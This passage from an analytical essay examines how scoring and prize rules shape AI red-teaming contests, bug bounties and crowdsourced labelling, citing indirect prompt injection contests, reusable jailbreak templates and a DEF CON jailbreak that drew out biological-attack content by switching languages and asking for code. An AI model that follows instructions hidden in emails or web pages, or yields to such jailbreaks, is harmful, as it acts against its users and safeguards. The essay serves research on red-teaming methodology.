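| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 41 |
| o3 (added late) | 13,958 | 349 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 15 |

The hardest model to break received more attempts than either Llama model. Contestants seem to have broken the weak models fairly quickly and then spent many more attempts on the strong ones, as an organiser would want. The rule against counting repeats probably helped, although some people may just enjoy a difficult target.

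Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, and speed decided their order. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably broken every behaviour on all the models that counted towards the ranking. If so, the leaderboard could no longer distinguish skill from speed. Anyone who expected to reach the maximum had a reason to reuse an attack that worked instead of spending time on a new kind. The organisers paid for variety only in the over-refusal category, where each person's entries had to be meaningfully different.

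Contestants could often reuse attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one template that worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B, with only the harmful request changed. An attack this general is an important discovery, but a contestant who applies it to 25 behaviours earns 25 breaks for finding one weakness.

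The top ten of almost 2,000 participants made at least 14% of all breaks and won about 31% of the prize money. The highest earner, who won $9,262, placed fourth on the main leaderboard, so a top place there was far from the only way to win money. Reputation also had financial value apart from the prizes, because the organisers promised the top ten fast-tracked job interviews, and Gray Swan later hired one of the five tied leaders as a red-team engineer.

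The organizers also banned contestants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. The ban stops contestants from copying one another, but it may also lead many of them to spend days rediscovering the same trick.

### How a few people supplied most of the attacks

A later Gray Swan contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The prize pool was $40,000.

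The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. The contest covered 41 scenarios, but this small group largely determined the mix of attacks used on them. If its members favored a particular technique, the data would overstate that technique's importance among attackers in general. In their comparison of attack strategies, Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy. They kept these attempts because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

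The researchers also searched the successful attacks for families that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes in wording, and found five. Four different people each supplied all the attacks in one family, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It came from one person, and might not have been found if that person had not taken part.

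How serious this concentration is depends on the contest's purpose. If the goal is to find a dangerous flaw, it helps that prizes attracted these four people and kept them working. But the 271,588 attempts provide much less independent evidence of how often attacks succeed than their number suggests. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for scenarios in which agents used tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow is justified only if the attempts are independent, which thousands of attempts by one person are not.

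### Why the attack success rate depends on the scoring rules

A contest's attack success rate depends on which behaviours people attack and when they stop. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 20% of the time for one forbidden behaviour and 2% of the time for a harder one. The same model can then have very different overall rates.

| How contestants spend their attempts | What would encourage this | Attack success rate |
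|---|---|---|
| Only on the easy behaviour | Points for every success, including repeats | 20% |
| Evenly on both | An organiser who assigns the attempts | 11% |
| On each behaviour until it breaks once | Points for the first break only | 3.6% |

In the last case, a contestant needs an average of five attempts to break the easy behaviour and 50 to break the hard one, so two breaks take 55 attempts. With *n* behaviours and success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the rate under this rule approaches

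*n* ÷ (1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*ₙ)

This is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the hardest behaviours. A rule against counting repeats can therefore improve task selection while making a model look safer than it would if repeats counted.

What contestants learn also changes the success rate. Suppose a contestant fails 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth attempt, then reuses the attack on nine other behaviours, where it works the first time. She has ten successes in 109 attempts, or 9.2%. If she then tries a second model and the attack works immediately on all ten behaviours, that model's rate is 100%, even if it would have been just as hard to break from scratch. This may have happened to o3 in the 2025 contest.

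Even with a fixed set of attempts, the success rate depends on what the organiser counts as an attempt. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses the Crucible platform, where 1.97% of individual queries succeeded, but in 48.79% of cases where a user took on a challenge, that user eventually solved it. In the indirect injection contest, people could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

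Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). They took the number of tries from a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and its rival got one.

Mistakes in judging add another bias. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that a judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

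TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of the researchers' examples, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly accepted failures for the first model and mostly rejected successes for the second. False acceptances matter even more when real successes are rare, as they are in these contests. If the true rate is 1% and the judge accepts 90% of real successes but also 2% of failures, the measured rate is nearly 2.9%.

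A leaderboard could make judging errors worse, because a contestant who discovers what the judge wrongly accepts can earn points without breaking the model. In the 2025 agent contest, automated judges gave instant verdicts, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Appeals would mostly have corrected wrongful rejections, since contestants competing for prizes had no reason to appeal against wrongful acceptances. The organisers later used a stricter automated judge when selecting attacks for a benchmark.

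### How well the organisers' safeguards work

To make their model comparison fairer, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the model that appeared first varied from person to person. This stops people from choosing a target for its brand or its place at the top of a list, but they can still find out after a few attempts which model is easiest to break.

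They also removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario, using a digital fingerprint called an MD5 hash. Near-copies would still count, because changing even one comma produces a new fingerprint and the method detects only exact copies.

Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. This is good evidence that the weakest models didn't do worse simply because more people attacked them. It is weaker evidence that the models faced similar amounts and quality of effort, because 50 people supplied most of the attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, and the results could depend heavily on which of the strongest contestants worked on each.

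The order of the models also stayed largely stable throughout the contest, and successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. A few lines on the researchers' graph rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an attack that worked widely. The stable order makes it unlikely that one unusual week decided the result. But if contestants consistently chose easier scenarios on some models than on others, the order would be stable and still misleading.

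The researchers' best evidence comes from replaying 2,679 successful attacks after the contest on every model that could run them, which removes the effect of how contestants had spent their time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate both in the contest (0.5%) and in the replay (2.5%). The order changed more among the most vulnerable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate in the contest, at 8.5%, but its 45% in the replay was lower than Nova 1 Premier's 51% and Qwen3 VL's 53%.

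The mix of tasks may be one reason. Gemini's contest rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer screen and 8.9% in those where it called tools. Three of the other models couldn't process images, so nobody could test them on the computer-screen scenarios.

The replay itself tends to make strong models look more secure, because many of its attacks were developed on weak models, and such attacks rarely worked on strong ones. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, which supports the conclusion that Opus was harder to break. The evidence for the rough ranking of the models is therefore fairly strong, but the exact rates deserve little weight, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading them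 as measures of security in real use.

### What other scoring rules reward

Microsoft and its partners made tasks worth more if few teams had solved them. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a contest in which people wrote emails that tried to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. The main phase had 40 tasks, each combining a model, a defence and a way of choosing which emails the assistant read. A team's points for a task were

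max(0.75, 0.95ᵏ) × 0.85ᵐ

where *k* is the number of teams that had solved it earlier and *m* is the total number that had solved it so far. The first factor rewards speed but never falls below 0.75. The second cuts the value of the task by 15% for everyone each time another team solves it.

| Teams that have solved the task | Points for the first team | Points for the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
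| 5 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Organisers often can't tell in advance how hard a flaw will be to find, and this rule lets them set its points afterwards. It would also give more points for tasks that people avoid because they are dull. A challenge like DEF CON's overcorrection might have been worth more only because few people tried it. The disadvantage is that contestants lose points by helping another team, even on tasks they have already solved.

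Even with the rule, the attack success rate was not a good measure of difficulty. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that teams often worked repeatedly on one task and then transferred a successful strategy to others. More than half of the 461,640 submissions repeated an earlier prompt, which the organisers allowed because the models sometimes responded differently to the same text. The organisers therefore compared tasks by team success rate, the number of teams that solved a task divided by the number that tried it. For one of the hardest set-ups, the team success rate was 60% against a text classifier, 32% against a second AI model acting as a guard, and 17% against all the defences combined.

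This measure counts each team only once per task, so persistent teams can't dominate it. It still depends on who takes part, because a hard task's success rate will look too high if only the best teams try it. To check for this, the researchers looked only at teams that had solved several tasks, and the order of the defences remained similar. Successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier and 506 against the AI guard.

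A contest can instead reward the shortest prompt that works. This gives contestants a reason to keep improving an attack after it succeeds, and short attacks make it easier for developers to see which part matters. But contestants would have little reason to explore flaws that appear only in long conversations. At DEF CON, the average conversation had 9.4 messages. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' finding that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. A prize for brevity could easily have steered people away from those strategies.

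Contestants in OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge for its gpt-oss model submitted written reports to judges. This format lets an organiser reward a new and well-explained flaw more than 50 variations on a known one. But it takes a lot of expert time, and contestants may choose flaws that make a good story. At a small contest during DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most interested its judges. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that DEF CON's 2024 event had already moved away from one-off prompts.

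The rules in *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, require every participant to work with every model in turn, which prevents people from concentrating on the weakest. Contestants who complete the same number of tasks are ranked by success rate, so someone who expects a close finish has a reason to avoid difficult tasks, much as forecasters can protect an average score by skipping uncertain questions.

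Gray Swan also runs a weekly competition in which every break earns ten experience points, whatever its difficulty. Participants can extend a streak just by logging in and attempting a challenge, and GitHub's records suggest that some people will do the minimum needed to maintain a streak. More usefully, participants earn a profile label for each kind of behaviour they attempt, which gives them a reason to try unfamiliar ones.

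### What contests find that other tests miss

The strongest argument for contests is that people adapt. A contestant whose attack fails can try a different one, while a fixed set of test attacks becomes less informative as developers train models to resist it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes this argument about models that resist known attacks. Contestants in the indirect injection contest successfully attacked all 13 models at least once.

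Attacks from LLMail-Inject succeeded far more often than benchmark attacks against both Meta SecAlign and GPT-5. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on existing benchmarks but 32% of the contest attacks that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed. GPT-5 let through at most 0.2% on several benchmarks for AI agents, compared with 22.8% of the contest attacks. Contestants had tested and refined their attacks, so the higher rates don't represent what a typical attacker would achieve, but they do show that the benchmarks had missed serious flaws.

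In the DEF CON contest, one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts, according to ITPro Today, but chatbots often repeated and expanded on false assumptions in contestants' questions. Ordinary users ask such questions by accident. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the contest, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what people already believe.

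Contests also produce attacks cheaply. The 2025 agent contest cost about $2.77 in prizes per break and the indirect injection contest about $4.63, excluding staff, judging and computing. Paying participants a fixed wage for the same work would almost certainly have cost far more. However, many of these breaks exploited the same few weaknesses, so the cost per distinct flaw was much higher.

Distorted task selection does less harm when the aim is only to find flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, since a single successful attack establishes that a flaw exists, whatever led the attacker to look for it. A ranking can still leave flaws undiscovered by drawing people to other tasks. The distortion misleads when someone treats the number of successes as a measure of a model's safety, or a lack of reports on a neglected topic as evidence that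 it has no problems.

### Incentives in the study of red-teaming instructions

Researchers have begun to test how the design of a red-teaming exercise affects its results. The review by Feffer and colleagues covered 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers, and identified 13 ways their instructions differed. These included incentives, length, examples, definitions of harm, and time limits, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

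In their simulations, the researchers gave an AI attacker instructions adapted from five real exercises, including the 2025 agent contest. Attack success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the target harm both produced more successes than descriptions in between. The wording of a contest's rules could therefore change its results even if the prizes stayed the same.

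The simulations did not vary incentives, which were marked "Not applicable." This was reasonable, because an AI attacker following a fixed procedure doesn't work harder for a prize or choose an easier target to protect its rank. Measuring how a leaderboard affects red-teaming would require comparing human contestants who compete for rank with others who attack the same models without a ranking.

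## Bug bounties, from software flaws to AI flaws

Unlike a red-teaming contest, a bug bounty can stay open for years, and researchers keep their scores when they move from one company's programme to another. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both run bounties for other organisations and rank researchers publicly. Some programmes also use these scores to decide whose reports to accept, so the scores affect both which flaws researchers look for and which ones an organisation hears about.

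### How HackerOne scores a report

HackerOne began scoring researchers because many reports were invalid. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports at 19%. Facebook's own programme received over 20 invalid reports for each valid one.

According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points and gains or loses points when a programme closes a report.

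| How the programme closes the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved (the flaw is real) | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that was not yet public | +2, or 0 if the flaw was already fixed |
| Informative (worth knowing, but nothing to fix) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a report that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. A flaw that earns an unusually large bounty therefore brings 57 points in total, and one that earns a small bounty brings 17.

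These values determine how sure a researcher should be before submitting. Suppose a report has probability *p* of being valid, and the programme will otherwise close it as not applicable. Without a bounty, the expected change in reputation is

7*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 5

This is positive if *p* is above 42%. If a valid report also earns a small bounty, the threshold falls to 23%. But if reviewers tend to close weak reports as "informative", a researcher usually loses nothing by submitting one.

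HackerOne also calculates two averages, Signal and Impact. Signal is the average points per report, from −10 to 7, and measures how often someone's reports are valid. Impact is the average points per bounty, from 0 to 50, and measures how serious their findings are. HackerOne added them because total reputation "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", according to its *Expanding Reputation*. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* compares two researchers with 141 points each. Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5, so Alice's next report is more likely to be valid and serious.

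Average scores discourage careless reports but can also discourage useful ones. A researcher with a Signal of 6 can expect it to fall after any report with less than about a 92% chance of being valid, assuming invalid reports are marked "not applicable". Forecasters with good average scores have a similar reason to skip uncertain questions.

A high reputation makes researchers eligible for invitations to private programmes, where they face less competition. If their reputation drops, HackerOne limits how many reports they can submit over a set period.

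### Points farming on Bugcrowd

Bugcrowd gives 40 points for a critical flaw, 20 for a high-priority one, 10 for a moderate one and 5 for a low one, according to its *Earning Cash Rewards*. Invalid reports lower a researcher's accuracy, which is valid reports divided by valid plus invalid ones. To qualify for private invitations, a researcher must have had accuracy above 50% and reported at least one valid flaw of moderate or higher priority in the last 90 days. Someone who spends four months on one difficult target could therefore lose eligibility.

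Bugcrowd has had to change its points rules several times. It used to give points for duplicate reports of low-severity flaws, and found that a few researchers were submitting large numbers of easily discovered flaws that others had almost certainly already reported. It stopped awarding points for duplicates of low- and moderate-priority flaws, but duplicates of more serious flaws still earn some.

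Points also drew researchers to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but pay nothing. Researchers seeking points overwhelmed the public programmes, and Bugcrowd reports that some went private or paused as a result. In June 2021 Bugcrowd stopped awarding points for reports to these programmes. Bugcrowd (2021) gives the example of a researcher who spends two weeks finding a flaw worth $20,000 and earns 40 points, the same as someone who submits eight minor flaws to an unpaid programme.

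This is close to what the multitask model predicts, since researchers put their effort where points were easiest to earn. But Bugcrowd did not publish counts from before and after these changes, so its posts are better evidence that farming was a nuisance than of how much it distorted the reports overall.

In 2021 Bugcrowd also began basing private invitations on demonstrated skills and earnings rather than points. Earnings reflect the value of a finding better than a flat 40 points does. But people already in well-paid private programmes have more chances to earn money, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

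### What researchers choose to work on, and why

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. It found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that a programme can hardly raise its payments fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. If an old programme stops receiving reports, the software may have become safer, or the researchers may have left.

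Researchers submit invalid reports because they would have to spend their own time checking a suspected flaw, while someone else has to read the bad report. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem, compares existing ways of encouraging researchers to check their findings, and proposes a new one that lets each researcher do as much checking as is efficient for them. A single accuracy requirement can't do this, because checking is much easier for some researchers than for others.

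Reputation may matter less to bounty hunters than the platforms assume. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate those factors and interviewed 24. The hunters rated money and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as among the least important. Scope, meaning what a programme allows people to test, was the factor that most distinguished one programme from another.

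The points farmers on Bugcrowd did care about their scores. Both findings could be true if only a minority chase points, as with badges on Stack Overflow. Some farmers believed, wrongly according to Bugcrowd, that more points would bring more private invitations, so they may have wanted points mainly as a way to earn money.

### What XBOW's first place measured

In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard (Abdullahi, 2025, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*). Its reputation score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human rival's, according to TechSpot. *The Road to Top 1*, by the company that built XBOW, describes what happened to the system's nearly 1,060 submissions.

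| Outcome at the time | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly by unpaid disclosure programmes | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW's staff | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

About 41% of the submissions had been accepted as real flaws, and programmes had fixed 12%. Under the points rules above, the 433 accepted reports would earn about 3,000 points before any bounties, while the 209 "informative" ones would lose none. Even if every "not applicable" report had carried the full penalty, they would have lost only 180 points in total. First place therefore rewarded finding many valid flaws quickly, and even a large number of unsuccessful reports hardly affected it.

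The leaderboard did not measure skill per target either. XBOW could scan thousands of websites at once, and the company built a scoring system to choose the most promising ones. It also grouped near-identical sites to avoid duplicating effort. This was sensible, but no individual could select tasks on that scale. A large share of XBOW's accepted reports went to unpaid programmes, the kind for which Bugcrowd had stopped awarding points four years earlier.

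XBOW still found serious problems. Over 90 days, programmes classified 54 of its submissions as critical and 242 as high severity, and it found a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected over 2,000 machines. It was also careful compared with what came later. Separate automated checks confirmed each finding, for example by loading a web page to see whether the malicious code ran, and staff reviewed reports before submission. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argued for checks that don't depend on AI because language models' reports of flaws are unreliable.

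*XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced in August 2025 that the system had ranked first in the world for the second quarter and that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. The company had wanted to prove that an AI could match human researchers, and the ranking had served that purpose.

### How AI-written reports overwhelmed reviewers

Most people who used AI to find flaws had no such checks. The best-documented case involves curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. In 2025 its small security team received many detailed, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report.

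Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies. LWN reports that he added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped answering honestly after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project ended its bounty and left HackerOne for GitHub. A month later Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake. The project went back to HackerOne but still offers no rewards.

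The false reports then largely disappeared, but the workload remained. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. If 100 reports had once contained five real vulnerabilities, 200 reports now contained about 30. The team also had 170 other reports to assess instead of 95, although many of these described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

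The reports may have improved at least partly because AI tools were getting better when the bounty ended. Stenberg asked other open-source projects, and maintainers of more than two dozen confirmed the same trend. The number of reports rose even without payment, so money was not the only reason people submitted them. They might have wanted public credit, practice, points or safer software, but curl's records don't show which.

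Later measures dealt with the volume of reports rather than their honesty. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest. From 26 October, it asked researchers to post low and medium-severity flaws publicly, where more people could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Many of the new ones involved strange combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by late October all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way, and that most were accurate but far too long.

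AI produces reports like these even when nobody is competing for points. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at the project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Some of the strain on reviewers therefore comes from how easy it is to find possible flaws, and it would remain if platforms abolished their rankings.

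Other programmes were still receiving mostly bad reports. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or otherwise poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because automated reports were increasing and the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

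Google's and curl's experiences seem contradictory. One possible explanation is that Google was still paying for these flaws and curl was not, so a weak report to Google had a small chance of earning money. But the projects also differ in size, fame and the kinds of flaws they accept, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of payment.

### Why reputation gates shut out newcomers

HackerOne lets a programme refuse reports from anyone below a chosen Signal. Node.js, an open-source system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in the month to mid-January 2026 and could not keep up. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project announced a minimum Signal of 1.0. If someone's counted reports are all either valid or not applicable, half must be valid to reach that score, because the average of 7 points for a valid report and −5 for one that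 is not applicable is 1.

The project at first let newcomers submit a limited number of reports. On 19 February it stopped accepting reports on HackerOne from new researchers without a Signal, and asked them to contact the security team through Slack instead.

Stenberg's bans failed because anyone he banned could open a new account. Requiring a good record makes such accounts useless, but it also excludes every genuine beginner.

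| | Researchers with a record | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Share that are valid | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Real flaws | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The gate reduces the number of reports to read by 80% but loses a third of the real flaws. That could be worthwhile if volunteers would otherwise miss flaws through exhaustion. It is much less worthwhile if newcomers tend to find different kinds of flaws, or if one of the four lost flaws is critical. Node.js did not publish how many valid reports had come from people below its threshold, which is the figure an organiser would most need before copying the rule.

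Gates can also move the problem to open programmes, which accept reports from everyone. HackerOne calculates Signal only after more than three closed reports, so a newcomer who wants to report one serious flaw to a gated programme must first report to others. The quickest way is to look for easy flaws in open programmes, which then receive more beginners' reports. If many programmes adopt gates, the open ones will face growing pressure to do the same.

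Other programmes have chosen softer measures. Bugcrowd moves reports from researchers with high accuracy to the front of the queue, according to a summary of Perry's *Introducing priority queue bypass*. Newcomers can still submit, though they may wait longer. Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. A cap gives people a reason to submit their best findings first and doesn't require a track record, but someone could get around it by opening several accounts.

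GitHub kept its public programme open but cut its payments. From 27 July 2026, a critical flaw earned a fixed $10,000, down from $20,000–$30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers in a permanent invitation-only tier could earn $30,000 or more for a flaw of the same severity. GitHub (2026) also promised them faster responses. Newcomers therefore have a reason to build a good record, but until they do, an equally dangerous flaw earns them at most a third as much.

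### Paying for flaws in an AI model

Software reviewers can often reproduce a flaw by following the same steps. Flaws in AI models are harder to confirm because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and some failures are expected. If a developer says that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, one harmful answer doesn't contradict the claim.

A contest at DEF CON in August 2024 tried to adapt bug bounties to this problem. Unlike the 2023 contest, it paid for written reports that experts had judged. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it violated its model card, a public document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. The organisers wrote ambitious claims into the card so that participants would have plenty to disprove. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495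 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool.

Reviewers asked whether each flaw was significant, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the card. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. To keep people engaged, the organisers began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures.

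The smaller payment encouraged participants, but it also led them to submit a large number of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Ten jailbreaks could earn as much as one systematic finding and were much faster to produce. At the end of the first day, the organisers stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure.

One security engineer responded much as the organisers hoped. He had relied on quick jailbreaks and was frustrated when they no longer counted. After several discussions with the reviewers, he won two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total earnings to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard. It is plausible that easy rewards can help people learn a harder task in this way, but the evidence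 is one person who also received a lot of individual help.

The winner of the prize for best single submission followed a similar path, according to an account published by CSET. The winner first got the model to explain a biological attack by asking in Japanese, requesting the answer as a computer program and then switching to Korean. This earned a first bounty after the winner added some statistics at the reviewers' suggestion. The new tier then required hundreds of samples, so the winner looked for a claim in the model card that was too broad. The card did not exclude legal advice, and the model readily summarised laws that did not exist.

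Eight prompts reliably produced such answers, but reviewers asked for 20, so the eventual winner wrote 12 more. The organisers changed the model card to warn users against relying on the model for professional advice. A points total for successful attacks would probably have rewarded the first finding as much as the second, even though ordinary users were far more likely to encounter the problem in the second.

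The strength of statistical evidence depends on how the prompts were chosen. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the chance of four or more failures in 20 independent attempts is under 2%, so four failures would be strong evidence that the true refusal rate is lower. But a participant who tries 400 prompts and submits the 20 most successful has shown very little about the overall rate. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so reviewers could check for this kind of selection. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

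McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system to filter out people who submit such reports and reduce reviewers' work. They also suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports, so that participants can see what a good report looks like and avoid submitting duplicates. Such a leaderboard could provide useful feedback without giving participants a personal total to inflate.

Neither change would have fixed the narrow choice of topics. The model card covered all common uses of a language model, but the vast majority of submissions were about how the model filtered harmful content. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the interests of people who attend a hacking conference. Bugcrowd's reputation system motivated some participants, but the exercise had no contest leaderboard that awarded points for quantity, so much of the imbalance probably came from who took part. The reviewers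 also had limited expertise, and they think they managed partly because the participants were so similar. To judge reports from a broader crowd, they would have needed more doctors, lawyers and people who know other cultures.

### What AI laboratories pay for

AI companies' own bounties in 2025 mostly paid for much narrower findings. In May, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The programme focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

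These terms avoid the many $50 jailbreak submissions, because partial successes and minor variations earn little or nothing. They suit a company that mainly wants to know whether anyone can defeat a particular safeguard. But paying only the first person to succeed gives others little reason to confirm the result or look for a different method.

Security bounties cover other flaws and can pay more. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $100,000 for exceptional security findings, such as ways to reach private data, but excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, paid up to $20,000, before bonuses, for flaws such as those that let hidden instructions make an AI product take harmful actions in someone's account. It excluded jailbreaks and problems with the content of a model's output, and directed people to report those through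 the product's feedback tools.

A researcher who found that a chatbot invents laws could therefore have won the top single prize at DEF CON but earned nothing under any of these programmes. Companies have reasons for such limits, since bad answers are easy to find, hard to judge and often impossible to fix one at a time. Still, bounty hunters regard scope as the main difference between programmes, and most who work for money will spend their time on the flaws that programmes pay for.

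## Labelling projects that rank their contributors

Galaxy Zoo, which opened in July 2007, asked volunteers to sort nearly a million telescope images of galaxies by shape. Unlike bug hunters, these volunteers didn't choose their targets; the site showed them one image at a time and they clicked on an answer. A ranking could therefore affect little except how many images they classified and how carefully. The site displayed a leaderboard of the 25 people with the most classifications until the team took it down that October.

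### Why Galaxy Zoo removed its leaderboard

Darch (2018), in *When Scientists Become Social Scientists*, studied the project's first four years by interviewing 13 team members and affiliated astronomers and 14 volunteers, and by observing the website and its forums over a long period. The team members described three groups of volunteers. A few competed for places on the leaderboard, and the team came to believe that these volunteers put speed before care. Others found the leaderboard discouraging. By October it took tens of thousands of classifications to get onto it, and some people concluded that the project valued only those who did a great deal. The third group didn't care about the leaderboard.

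The team learned about the first group partly from emails in which people on the leaderboard complained that others on it could not possibly be classifying properly. The team also speculated that some volunteers had written programs to enter random answers. The people complaining were rivals with an interest in discrediting those above them, but they also knew better than most how long an honest classification takes.

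At the end of July, a team member asked on the forum why people took part. By October volunteers had posted over 100 replies, and none mentioned the leaderboard. If more than 3% of volunteers were motivated by it, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰). But forum users are not a random sample, and people may prefer to say they love astronomy. Even a rare motive can affect a lot of data if the people who have it each classify tens of thousands of images.

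The case against the leaderboard therefore rests on the team's judgement, with no comparison of accuracy before and after its removal. The team also had a statistical reason to worry about discouraged volunteers, because the biases of a few individuals affect the results less when many people each classify a few galaxies.

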